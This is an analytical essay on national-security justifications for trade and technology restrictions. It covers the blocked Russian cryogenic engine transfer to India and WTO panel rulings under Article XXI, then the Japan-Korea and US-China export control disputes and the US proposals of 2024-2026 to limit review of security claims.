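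The most direct evidence comes from Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space negotiators, who told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling the contract would eliminate a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market. He added that American business would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Koptev was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to exaggerate its benefits. His remarks are also much better evidence of Russia's motives than of America's.

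### How dangerous was the technology?

The engine was well within Category I. According to The Week, the control list covers engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. India's engine was to produce 7.5 tonnes of thrust, or about 74,000 newtons, and would have passed that limit after 15 seconds. The Week puts the impulse of the engine and its stage at 50 times the limit. Prasad, Jishnu and Girish Kumar, in *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, argue that the engines were exempt from Category I because they were an integral part of a rocket stage. This is unconvincing because Category I also includes rocket stages.

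An engine can meet the definition and still be poorly suited to a missile. Sixty scientists, many of them American, pointed out at the time that liquid hydrogen cannot be stored in a missile and has to be loaded at extremely low temperatures. This makes it a poor fuel for an army that wants to keep its missiles hidden or fire them at short notice. The scientists also noted that no country had ever used a hydrogen engine to power a ballistic missile.

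The know-how was more worrying than the engines. The contract included drawings, materials, production equipment and training. Some of the skills involved, such as joining metal in a vacuum to make the thrust chamber, could also be used to build engines that burn other fuels. ISRO later took a long time to master this technique. Lynn Davis, the chief American negotiator, said the know-how and equipment would have enabled India to apply the technology widely to military purposes.

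India's record supported that concern. It had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and a ballistic missile, Agni, in 1989. Prasad and colleagues cite a study that traced significant components of both Agni and an earlier Indian satellite launcher to technology imported in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly from the United States and West Germany. Suppliers therefore had good reason to think that technology provided for an Indian launcher could be used in a missile.

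The safety case was therefore reasonable for withholding the know-how but weak for withholding finished engines. The 1993 settlement likewise blocked the transfer of know-how but allowed the sale of engines. This was narrower than Washington's May 1992 demand to end the whole deal, and India was able to keep developing its rocket.

The refusal may also have come too late to keep all of the technology from India. Indian scientists claimed in 1993 that their colleagues had already obtained the engine drawings. The settlement may not have ended Russian help with Indian missiles either. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* collects press reports that Russia helped India with a submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s.

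### India's own engine and its entry to the regime

India first flew its new rocket with a Russian engine in April 2001, but the rocket left its satellite in too low an orbit. ISRO used six of the seven Russian engines between 2001 and 2010, and two of those flights failed. *India-Russia Space Cooperation* (Pareek and Gubin, 2021) says ISRO developed its own cryogenic stage from the Russian engines. Flight International had expected an Indian engine to be ready by about 2000. The first one failed in flight in 2010, and ISRO flew one successfully in 2014.

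Prasad and colleagues blame the lost technology transfer for part of the delay, and report that India had less than 2 percent of the global space industry in 2021. It is hard to know how much larger that share would have been with Russian help, because cryogenic engines are difficult to build and India had other disadvantages. The denial delayed India, but India eventually developed the capability that its suppliers had refused to share.

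India joined the missile regime in 2016 with American support. It still had nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, but the United States wanted a partner against China, as it had when it sought India's nuclear exemption in 2008. Prasad and colleagues conclude that a country can make its missile ambitions legitimate by becoming an American ally. India's admission does suggest that the regime's members judge danger partly by their relations with a buyer. This can be sensible, since a friend's missile is less threatening than an enemy's, but it leaves a refused buyer with no technical standard to meet.

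Membership did not by itself give India access to American launch technology. Since September 1993, American policy had been not to encourage launcher programmes that the United States had not supported before 1987, even in member countries. In practice, the United States helped only the European and Japanese programmes. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) argues that Washington had turned the regime's presumption of denial into a policy of denial and applied it even to close allies without weapons of mass destruction.

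The 1987 cut-off favoured established launchers over newcomers, whatever its purpose. It was a poor tool for protectionism, however, because no other country interpreted the rules as strictly as the United States did. Wilson and Swope say the policy encouraged allies such as South Korea to rely on Russian suppliers, so it cost American exporters sales without keeping the new rockets off the market.

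### The American policy change of 2025

On 3 January 2025 President Biden signed a memorandum loosening US export policy under the regime. Officials may now consider exports of Category I launchers, drones and military missiles case by case for "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House. Complete production facilities remain off limits, and the United States still generally won't help non-members develop Category I military missiles. The stated aims include strengthening allies' defences and the American defence industry.

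The change was clearly connected with India. Deccan Herald's *US to update its MTCR export control policies for India* (2024) reported that a White House official had said in December that it would help commercial space cooperation with "close partners like India". The national security adviser announced the change during a visit there. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government did not release the memorandum's text, and by March the government had not confirmed which countries qualified. A country whose application failed could not check whether Washington had treated a similar applicant better.

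Van Diepen objects to the new policy partly on security grounds. The United States has long opposed Iranian and North Korean launchers by arguing that launchers and missiles are interchangeable. That argument is harder to make if Washington helps some non-members build launchers while refusing to help with their missiles. Other suppliers could also claim the same discretion and sell to America's adversaries.

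He also objects on commercial grounds, warning that the changes "will badly undercut the U.S. missile, UAV, and SLV industries" (the last two are drones and space launchers) because American exports will support foreign competitors. His warning shows that a career non-proliferation official counted protection from competitors among the old policy's benefits, which buyers had long suspected. It does not establish that the government adopted the policy to protect those industries.

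The Trump administration has continued in the same direction. Its new space transportation policy, published on 20 August 2026, requires the State and Commerce departments to update export controls within 120 days, by 18 December. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Wilson, who now runs his own company, welcomes the order but complains that the detailed export regulations still largely do not reflect the 2025 change. He also criticises draft rules from 2024 for restricting American firms without considering what foreign competitors already sell.

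## The first WTO rulings on national security, 2016–2022

The 1986 panel on the American embargo of Nicaragua could not examine the security exception because the United States had insisted on excluding it from the panel's mandate. In 2016 Ukraine brought a complaint against Russia that led to the first formal interpretation of the exception's emergency clause, and by the end of 2022 WTO panels had decided six more security cases. The panels refused to take a government's word that a measure served its security, but the test they developed is better at excluding ordinary trade disputes than at detecting protectionism.

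A WTO case starts with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally three trade specialists from other countries. The panellists read written arguments, question both sides at hearings and consider the views of other interested members, known as third parties. They report on whether the disputed measure breaks WTO rules and, if it does, recommend that the defending government bring it into line. WTO members adopt the report unless they all agree not to or one side appeals. A defendant alone can no longer block a panel or narrow its mandate. Panels are meant to finish within about six months, but security cases have taken much longer. China began its case against American steel tariffs in April 2018, according to *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), and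 the panel did not rule until December 2022.

### Russia's transit restrictions and the four-step test

After a change of government in Kyiv in early 2014, Ukraine signed an association agreement with the European Union instead of joining the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union led by Russia. Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. From January 2016, Russia required all road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan, and later Kyrgyzstan, to enter Russia through Belarus under special seals. In July, it banned the transit of goods on which the customs union charged import duty and goods already under Russian counter-sanctions. It allowed exceptions only if the Kazakh or Kyrgyz authorities asked for them and Russia agreed.

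Ukraine complained in September 2016 that the restrictions violated the GATT's guarantee of free transit (DS512). Russia did not contest the details. It invoked the emergency clause, argued that the clause was self-judging, and described the emergency only through hypothetical questions about a neighbour that had lost control of its border.

*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, the WTO panel report of 5 April 2019, set out a four-step test. The panel first decides for itself whether one of the circumstances listed in Article XXI(b) exists. Russia had read the words "which it considers" as covering the whole of paragraph (b). The panel accepted that the grammar allowed this reading but rejected it, because the list is meant to limit a state's discretion and could not do so if the same state decided whether each circumstance existed. The drafting history supported the panel's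 view.

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they also affect defence, military or public-order interests. The state must also act during the emergency, and Sweden's shoe quotas would not have met this condition.

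Next, the state defines its essential security interests, which the panel understood as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state can generally decide for itself what those interests require, since states perceive threats differently, but it must do so in good faith. The panel's example of bad faith was a government that escaped its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as essential security interests. This step comes closer than any other to an explicit rule against disguised protectionism.

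The state must then describe those interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The closer the situation is to armed conflict, the less detail is required. When there is fighting on a country's border, the interests at stake are obvious, so a brief statement is enough. In peacetime, outsiders cannot easily guess what military purpose a trade restriction serves, so the government has to explain it. A pretext is therefore harder to sustain in peacetime, because the government must name a threat that others can assess. Governments at war receive the least scrutiny, although a war can be good cover for helping a domestic industry.

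Finally, the measure must be plausible as a way of protecting the stated interests. It fails only if it is so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that the state could not plausibly have adopted it for that purpose. If the measure passes, the state alone decides whether it was necessary, because otherwise the words "which it considers" would have no effect. A panel therefore does not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

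Russia passed all four steps. The UN General Assembly had described the situation as involving armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel found Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" because the security of the border was so obviously at stake. Ukraine argued that the restrictions were retaliation for its agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement taking effect, but thought this only partly explained them, because Ukraine's choice of closer ties with the European Union was connected with the events that led to the emergency. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

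### Economic motives and the plausibility test

The panel did not examine how Russia had chosen the goods it banned. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) examines that choice and finds that it made little sense as a security measure. Because the ban depended partly on customs duty, small technical differences decided what could cross Russia. Passenger railway coaches with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour carried a 10 percent duty and were banned, while faster coaches were duty-free and were not banned. One kind of large welded pipe was exempt from the ban because it had a heavy concrete shell, but the other four kinds in the same customs category were banned.

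Most of Ukraine's main exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were dutiable. Sales to Kazakhstan fell from $2.1 billion in 2013 to about $400 million in 2016, dropping 44 percent in 2016 alone. More than half of the fall came in 2014, before the 2016 restrictions, when Ukraine's exports were shrinking nearly everywhere. The 2017 figures are better evidence of the restrictions' effect, because exports to other destinations, including Russia, began to grow again, but exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did not.

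Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen conclude that Russia's motives were economic and geopolitical. They attribute the choice of goods partly to tariff revenue. This is the weakest part of their case, because they estimate that the affected trade had brought the customs union at least $70 million in duty in 2013, and a government interested in revenue would not ban goods that produced it. They argue more convincingly that Russia chose dutiable goods so that the ban would cover most of the traffic and punish Ukraine for its trade policy. Smugglers would also gain most from unloading dutiable goods in Russia on the way, but that is a customs problem rather than a military one.

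But retaliation is not necessarily protectionism. Showing that Russia was protecting its industry would require evidence that Russian makers of pipe or railway wagons took over Ukraine's sales in Kazakhstan, and the two scholars did not look for it. They also ask whether weakening an enemy's economy counts as protecting one's own security, a question the panel left open. If it does, almost any trade restriction between hostile states would be plausible as a security measure.

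Critics call the panel's reasoning circular, since the panel accepted that the restrictions served Russia's security largely because they arose from the same events as the emergency. They also argue that a real threat would have called for a ban on all Ukrainian cargo, or on goods selected for security reasons. Expecting a total ban is unattractive because it would reward a government for choosing the broadest restriction. But it is reasonable to ask why a government that fears dangerous cargo would restrict goods according to their rate of duty.

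The plausibility test, as the panel applied it, will rarely catch a measure with mixed motives. A panel asks whether security could explain the measure, and it can even when the government also had another reason. For example, a country at war might ban a neighbour's steel both because the trains might carry weapons and because its own steelmakers want the market. The ban would pass even if the steelmakers' lobbying was the deciding factor. To detect the protectionism, a panel would have to ask whether the government would have imposed the same ban without the commercial gain.

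A panel can test a measure more easily when its parts are separable. For example, a panel could have accepted the American launch agreements of the 1990s that safeguarded satellite technology and rejected those that limited prices. In the Russian case, the panel could have considered separately whether customs duty was a plausible way to identify dangerous goods.

### Broadcast piracy in Saudi Arabia

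The panel in Qatar's complaint against Saudi Arabia (DS567) distinguished between the measures at issue. Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut all relations with Qatar on 5 June 2017. A Qatari company, beIN, held exclusive rights to broadcast many sports in the region. *Qatar's WTO dispute with Saudi Arabia* (Stewart, 2020) describes how a Saudi pirate service called beoutQ used beIN's material without permission. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had stopped beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights and had failed to prosecute the pirates.

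*Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* fell under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception has the same emergency clause as the GATT. In its report of 16 June 2020, the panel found that both measures broke the agreement and then applied the Transit test to each. It accepted that an emergency had existed since the break in relations, and that Saudi Arabia had stated an interest in protecting itself from terrorism and extremism.

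The obstacles to hiring lawyers passed the plausibility test because they fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The failure to prosecute beoutQ did not pass, because Saudi prosecutors could have charged it without dealing with beIN or any other Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from outside Qatar. Sanklecha (2020), in *A Look at the WTO Panel Report in 'Saudi Arabia'*, notes that FIFA, La Liga and the Premier League had joined a public protest against beoutQ.

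The ruling shows that a measure can fail the plausibility test even during a genuine emergency. The panel did not base its decision on who profited. Both measures helped the pirates, since a victim without a lawyer cannot easily sue, but the panel excused only one.

### American steel and aluminium tariffs

The American tariffs looked more like traditional protectionism. In March 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. The government argued that global excess production capacity, especially in China, was leading to imports that weakened industries the country needed for defence.

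On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled on complaints from China (DS544), Norway (DS552), Switzerland (DS556) and Türkiye (DS564). The same three panellists heard all four. In China's case, USTR argued that the words "which it considers" also let a state decide whether there is an emergency. In Norway's case, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argued that the emergency clause limits when a state may act, but not which security interests it may protect.

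The panels rejected the defence. In the Chinese case, the WTO (2022) panel found that the United States had charged duties above the limits it had promised to respect and had not treated all members alike. The panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. Global overcapacity was a serious economic concern that many governments shared, but the tensions it caused were not grave enough to count as such an emergency. According to Third World Network, the panels in all four cases recommended that the United States bring its duties into line with the rules.

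Because the panels found no emergency, they never considered whether the tariffs plausibly served national security. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a legal blog post written when the Transit report appeared, had suggested that American military operations abroad would qualify as an emergency, but that the government would struggle to connect them with steel tariffs. The rulings therefore do not prove that the tariffs were protectionist. A finding that the tariffs had no plausible connection to national security would have exposed a weakness in the tariffs themselves, but the panels found only that the international situation did not allow the United States to use the exception. A sincere attempt to preserve steel mills for a future war would have failed for the same reason.

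Other facts, which the panels did not have to weigh, make the protectionist explanation more likely. American steelmakers were an obvious beneficiary of the duties, which also applied to Norway, a NATO ally. A subsidy would have been a narrower measure, as it would have been for Sweden's shoe factories.

The United States called the ruling flawed and refused to remove the duties. According to NDTV (2022), USTR said it would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened both the American metals industries and national security. A government that gives both reasons may believe both, so a test of sincerity would not settle the matter either.

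### The origin mark for Hong Kong goods

The last ruling of the period, in dispute DS597, concerned origin labels on goods made in Hong Kong. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, President Trump declared that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment. The United States then required goods made there to be marked as coming from China. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, challenged the requirement.

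*United States – Origin Marking Requirement*, the WTO panel report of 21 December 2022, found that the label broke the GATT's rule on equal treatment in marks of origin. The United States had argued that the loss of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong was an emergency. The panellists compared the English text of Article XXI with the equally authoritative French and Spanish versions, which refer to grave international tension, and concluded that an emergency means a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. Unlike the Transit panel, they did not require the emergency to involve military or public-order interests.

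The panelists agreed that many governments were deeply concerned about Hong Kong, and that some had suspended extradition treaties or changed their visa rules. But the United States and Hong Kong still cooperated on taxation, air services and parcel delivery, and traded much as before. No government had cut diplomatic or economic relations with Hong Kong, as Saudi Arabia had with Qatar. The finding that there was no emergency was still not obvious, because even the European Union, which usually favours review, thought there were significant signs of one.

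This reasoning could encourage governments to escalate. The panel's evidence against an emergency included continued trade and the exclusion of import restrictions from an American sanctions law on Hong Kong. A government may therefore find a few limited measures harder to defend than a complete break in relations. The Transit panel had also said that it did not matter which state was responsible for an emergency, so a government could in principle help create the emergency it relies on. Few governments would end all trade to protect an industry, because their exporters would lose more than most import barriers are worth.

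### What the rulings test

| Dispute | Measure | Emergency? | Plausible connection? | Security defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, DS512, April 2019 | Restrictions on transit from Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| Saudi Arabia, DS567, June 2020 | Obstacles to hiring lawyers | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| Saudi Arabia, DS567, June 2020 | Failure to prosecute piracy | Yes | No | Failed |
| United States, DS544, DS552, DS556 and DS564, December 2022 | Steel and aluminium duties | No | Not examined | Failed |
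| United States, DS597, December 2022 | Origin mark for Hong Kong goods | No | Not examined | Failed |

The emergency requirement is useful because it keeps governments from invoking the exception in ordinary commercial disputes. A government cannot invoke the exception simply because foreign competitors are cheaper or an industry is in decline. If the exception were fully self-judging, the United States would have won all five of its cases by invoking it.

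The outcomes do not match the evidence of protectionism, however. No American industry had an obvious stake in the Hong Kong label, yet the panel ruled against it. Russia's restrictions were upheld even though Russia had chosen some of the goods by their rate of duty. The panels did not ask who profited, whether the government treated its own firms the same way, or whether a narrower measure would have been enough, which are three of the five questions that help expose a protectionist denial.

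The security exception is also much easier to invoke during a real war. The Hong Kong panel noted that a war between two countries can create an emergency for others. A distant government could therefore cite such a war, and whether its trade measure was allowed would then depend on the good-faith and plausibility requirements. It is uncertain how strict these are outside a direct conflict, because the panels in the American cases never reached them.

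### Can trade judges assess security?

As a third party in the Transit case, the United States argued that no legal standard exists for judging what a state considers its essential security interests, and that such questions are political. It repeated the point in the Hong Kong case, calling the judgment that a situation is serious, dangerous and in need of action "inherently subjective".

The WTO panel in the Hong Kong case compared assessing relations between countries to measuring a room's temperature, which a thermometer can do even when people disagree about whether the room is warm. A panel can use facts such as broken diplomatic ties to place relations on a scale from friendly cooperation to complete breakdown, without deciding whether the accusations behind a quarrel are true. The Saudi panel, for example, took no position on Saudi Arabia's allegations about Qatar.

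This is a good answer for emergencies, since most of the evidence is public. It does not show that three trade specialists could judge how dangerous a particular machine or chip would be in a rival's hands. The panels avoided that problem by letting the state judge what was necessary, so in practice they conceded much of the American argument. Their restraint makes the rulings easier for governments to accept, but it also lets a government impose a much broader restriction than the danger requires.

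Secrecy makes security claims harder to review. Russia cited paragraph (a) of Article XXI, which protects sensitive information, and told the panel very little. The panel relied instead on public facts and on UN resolutions that Ukraine had submitted, and Ukraine complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen recall Hahn's suggestion that a state that withholds the facts might lose the exception's protection. They also propose letting outside security experts examine how a measure relates to the interest it is supposed to protect. That would be especially useful for export denials.

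All these rulings were decided under the emergency clause, but controls on dual-use exports fit better under the clause on arms and military supplies. That clause requires no emergency, but the action must be "relating to" traffic in those goods. The WTO panel in the Transit case noted that earlier rulings had interpreted the same words in Article XX to require a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim, which a panel can assess objectively. Under that standard, plausibility would not be enough to justify an export denial. The panel did not need to apply the standard because Russia had relied only on the emergency clause.

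## Technology export controls at the WTO and the dispute over review, 2019–2026

South Korea's complaint against Japan in 2019 (DS590) could have produced the first ruling on the arms-trade clause, the part of the security exception that best fits dual-use exports. China's complaint against American chip controls (DS615) raised the same question three years later. Neither case led to a ruling, and the United States has since tried to persuade other members that panels should never issue one.

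### Japan's controls on three chipmaking materials

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter export licensing for fluorinated polyimide, resist polymers and hydrogen fluoride, which South Korean firms needed to make chips and displays. Exporters had been able to use bulk licences, which normally last three years and cover repeated shipments, but from 4 July they had to apply for individual licences. Japan also took South Korea off its "white list" of trusted destinations, and South Korea removed Japan from its own.

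The announcement followed rulings in 2018 by South Korea's Supreme Court, which ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during World War II. Japan considered that issue closed. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) said that export controls depend on trust between governments, according to BSS/AFP's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019). JIIA's *Potential Conflict between the WTO System and the Security Trade Control System* (2021) reports that Japan also cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls and cases of "improper management". Japan did not say what those cases were, so outsiders could not check whether anyone had diverted the materials to military use.

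Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, denied at the time that the change was protectionist, and the facts mostly support that denial. Japan's chemical makers had little to gain from delaying sales to chip and screen makers, which did not compete with them. The measure was also fairly narrow, since exporters could still apply for licences. METI announced the first approval on 8 August, five weeks after the controls began.

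South Korea alleged political retaliation. Its complaint said the controls rested on "political considerations", according to the American Society of International Law's *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*. Consultations in October and November 2019 failed, and South Korea asked for a panel the following June. According to the WTO's summary of the meeting, reproduced in antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* (2020), South Korea complained of delays, uncertainty and extra costs. Japan invoked Article XXI and said all three materials had military applications. The United States, an ally of both, said a measure based on national security was not for the WTO to judge, and suggested mediation. South Korea repeated its request in July, and this time the panel was established automatically, Third World Network reported.

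As a third party in the case about Russian transit restrictions, Japan had argued that a state invoking the exception should identify its security interests and explain why its action was necessary. Undisclosed cases of mismanagement would hardly have met that standard. But Japan might have won anyway, because the arms-trade clause concerns how a measure relates to military supplies, and checking who will use a dual-use chemical is obviously connected to keeping it from an army. A panel could have accepted that connection without deciding whether the court rulings had prompted the controls.

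The two governments settled in March 2023. Early that month South Korea announced that it would compensate the wartime labourers without asking Japan to contribute, although victims and the opposition party strongly objected. Officials discussed export controls from 14 to 16 March, and on the 16th President Yoon met Prime Minister Kishida in Tokyo. METI announced that day that it would restore the bulk licences. South Korea completed the withdrawal of its complaint a week later, according to The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023).

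Japan's official reason was that South Korea had improved its export control authority. This may be true, since the two sides had held no formal dialogue on the subject for three years and Japan needed to catch up. But just before announcing the decision, METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) also mentions that South Korea would withdraw its WTO complaint. Withdrawing a complaint does not help keep hydrogen fluoride out of a weapons programme. Together with the timing of the compensation plan, this suggests that Japan used the controls at least partly as leverage in a political dispute. That would make them a misuse of a security justification, though not disguised protectionism.

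### China's complaint about American chip controls

China requested consultations with the United States on 12 December 2022, two months after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The complaint also covers supercomputer items and related services and technology. Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reports that China mainly accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and breaking core WTO rules. The Chinese commerce ministry also said the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs* in The Sun (Malaysia).

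China could fairly easily show that the controls conflict with the GATT's ordinary rules, because the United States was using licences to restrict exports to one member. The case would then depend on the security exception. Invoking the emergency clause would be risky for the United States, because it still traded heavily with China and the Hong Kong panel had just counted continuing trade as evidence against an emergency. The arms-trade clause would suit the United States better, but would require it to show a close and genuine relationship between the restricted items and military supplies. That relationship is easier to show for a supercomputer used to design weapons than for every advanced chip a Chinese company might buy.

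The United States was willing to discuss the controls but not to let a WTO panel judge them. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, citing its firms' 26 percent share of global semiconductor revenue, USTR agreed but added that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement".

The dispute appears to have gone no further than consultations, and no panel has ruled on it. China had little to gain from pursuing the case, because the United States could have stopped an unfavourable ruling from taking effect.

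### How an appeal can bury a ruling

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs at least three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and the body stopped functioning around 2020 and now has no members. Governments can still file appeals, which lawyers call appealing into the void, and the WTO's members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Without an adopted report, the losing government has no legal duty to comply, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

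Saudi Arabia appealed the broadcast piracy ruling in 2020, and the United States appealed the rulings on its metal tariffs and the Hong Kong origin mark in January 2023. Of the seven security rulings between 2019 and 2022, members have adopted only the one on Russian transit, in which the government invoking the security exception won. The panels established that they could reject a security claim, but no government has yet been legally bound by such a rejection.

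On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States again refused, saying that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments never accepted, and counting 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. This complaint is much broader than security, but Kho and colleagues report that Washington has made agreement on the security exception a condition of restoring dispute settlement.

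Some members have worked around the problem through the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration. China takes part but the United States does not, so the arrangement cannot be used for the chip complaint. At a session on 27 October 2026, members also discussed making panel reports final. That would end appeals into the void, but it would make the United States even more eager to keep security cases away from panels, since a single adverse report would then be binding.

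### Compensation without a finding of breach

At a meeting on 27 January 2023, the United States responded to the rulings against it by saying that the WTO had made a mistake when it began judging national security. It said it would seek an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI. Such an interpretation is a decision by the members on what a treaty provision means, and later panels must follow it. The WTO Agreement allows three-quarters of the members to adopt one, but in practice members decide by consensus. South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) records that African, Caribbean and Pacific governments have formally defended that practice. A US proposal that relied on consensus would need the consent of China, among others.

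The American ambassador, María Pagán, objected that the rulings seemed to bar a state from protecting itself until after "irreparable damage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*. Her criticism of the emergency clause is fair, but it applies less to technology exports, because the arms-trade clause lets a government refuse to supply a potential enemy's army in peacetime and still defend the refusal before a panel.

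The United States made its formal proposal on security disputes in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) traces it to the January 2023 announcement. Under the proposal, each state would judge its own security needs, but a member harmed by a security measure could bring a non-violation claim. The United States had already called such claims the appropriate redress when it commented as a third party on Qatar's complaint against the United Arab Emirates, according to IELP Blog's *Non-Violation Claims Against National Security Measures* (2019).

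Non-violation claims, which have existed since the GATT began, let a government seek redress without showing that another government broke a rule. The complainant must identify a benefit that it could reasonably have expected under the agreement, such as sales resulting from a tariff cut, and show that the other government's measure has reduced that benefit. If it succeeds, the other government can keep the measure but should offer a satisfactory adjustment, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree, the complainant can seek permission to withdraw concessions of equivalent value. Delegates promised this redress for security measures in 1947.

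Non-violation complaints suit import restrictions better than technology denials. If a country promises a low tariff on steel and later raises it on security grounds, the exporting country can point to the promise and estimate its lost sales. A country that is refused chips may have no comparable promise to cite, because governments negotiate mainly over access to one another's markets and seldom promise to keep selling a product. It must also show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure. The United States has controlled strategic exports since the late 1940s, so it could argue that China should have expected more controls when it joined the WTO in 2001.

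Compensation would also depend on repairing the appeals system. A panel would still have to rule on the non-violation claim, and the losing government could block that ruling too by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. The December 2024 proposal would therefore give a refused buyer little unless the United States also agreed to let the rulings take effect.

### From compensation to noting the invocation

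The Trump administration kept the demand for an interpretation but appears to have dropped the compensation. In its first reform paper, in December 2025, it reasserted that the exception had always been self-judging, as Shaw (2026) told a congressional committee. The drafting history is less clear, since American negotiators' own papers from the 1940s contain support for both sides of that question. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, described the reform paper's wider demands, including changes to equal treatment of members, as a "maximalist" agenda.

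A second paper followed on 23 March 2026, three days before trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In it, the United States proposed that each member decide for itself what its security requires and whether one of the circumstances listed in Article XXI exists. If a member invoked the exception, a panel would "note the invocation" in its report without examining the claim.

| Approach | What the panel decides | What a successful complainant can obtain |
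|---|---|---|
| Rulings of 2019–2022 | Whether a listed circumstance exists and whether the measure could plausibly protect security | A recommendation to bring the measure into line |
| US proposal, December 2024 | Whether the measure reduced an expected benefit | Compensation, or permission to retaliate, while the measure stays |
| US proposal, March 2026 | Nothing about the security claim | No remedy mentioned |

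IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the compensation route is still available. The March text does not mention it. Read literally, an instruction that a panel's report only note the invocation of the security exception would also prevent the panel from assessing harm.

The main argument in the March paper is that litigation over security is futile, because no state would withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. Experience with the metal tariffs supports this. But the argument is no reason to drop compensation, which lets the state keep its measure. The argument also depends on the state being sincere. A government using security as a pretext does not believe the measure is necessary, and might give it up if a panel exposed the pretext.

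The paper is stricter about other trade measures. It says transparency is vital to fair competition and calls for consequences for members that fail to notify subsidies and similar measures, but it would let a government invoke security without giving a reason.

### Yaoundé and after

Most WTO members think panels can review the use of the exception, and opposition to the American position predates the paper. At a March 2026 meeting of the WTO's General Council, Brazil argued that major economies' use of the security exception disrupted trade far more than the special treatment of developing countries, which Washington wanted to curtail (Third World Economics, *WTO reform talks deadlocked ahead of MC14*, 2026). The United States rejected the draft reform plan that a Norwegian facilitator had prepared for ministers, calling it immature and ambiguous.

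The plan for Yaoundé included four sessions on reform, covering foundational issues, decision-making, development and fair competition, but none specifically on security. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that ministers discussed reform for a day and reached no meaningful outcome. The talks resumed in Geneva with new facilitators, but a General Council meeting in October ended without decisions on the proposed reforms, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

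Members have also held three information sessions on dispute settlement since September, though Trade β Blog had reported no movement on that subject since December 2024. The American interpretation therefore remains a proposal, but in practice Washington already has much of what it wants, because it can block any adverse ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

### Reviewing the reasons or pricing the harm

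The December 2024 proposal raises a question that matters beyond the WTO: should an outside body judge a supplier's reasons for a refusal, or require the supplier to compensate for the harm without judging those reasons?

Pricing security claims would spare a panel from needing secret intelligence or accusing a government of lying. Allies could settle a dispute without either side conceding that the security claim was false. A price might also discourage casual claims, since a government that sincerely feared a weapon would presumably pay more to withhold the technology than one protecting a domestic industry.

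But compensation does not always deter protectionism. In the invented case from the opening section, a supplier was 10 million better off refusing to sell a machine to a future competitor. If the machine's price was 11 million and the buyer expected to make 12 million from using it, the refusal would cost the buyer 1 million, and a supplier that paid full compensation would still be 9 million ahead. Refusing would remain profitable even if the supplier also had to pay the 8 million that the buyer's customers would have saved. At the WTO, the protected firm would pay nothing. Its government would lower tariffs on other goods, or the buyer's government would raise tariffs on goods from unrelated exporters. Those exporters might then lobby against the restriction, but only if the buyer's market was large enough to matter to them, so Nicaragua could not have put much pressure on the United States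 this way.

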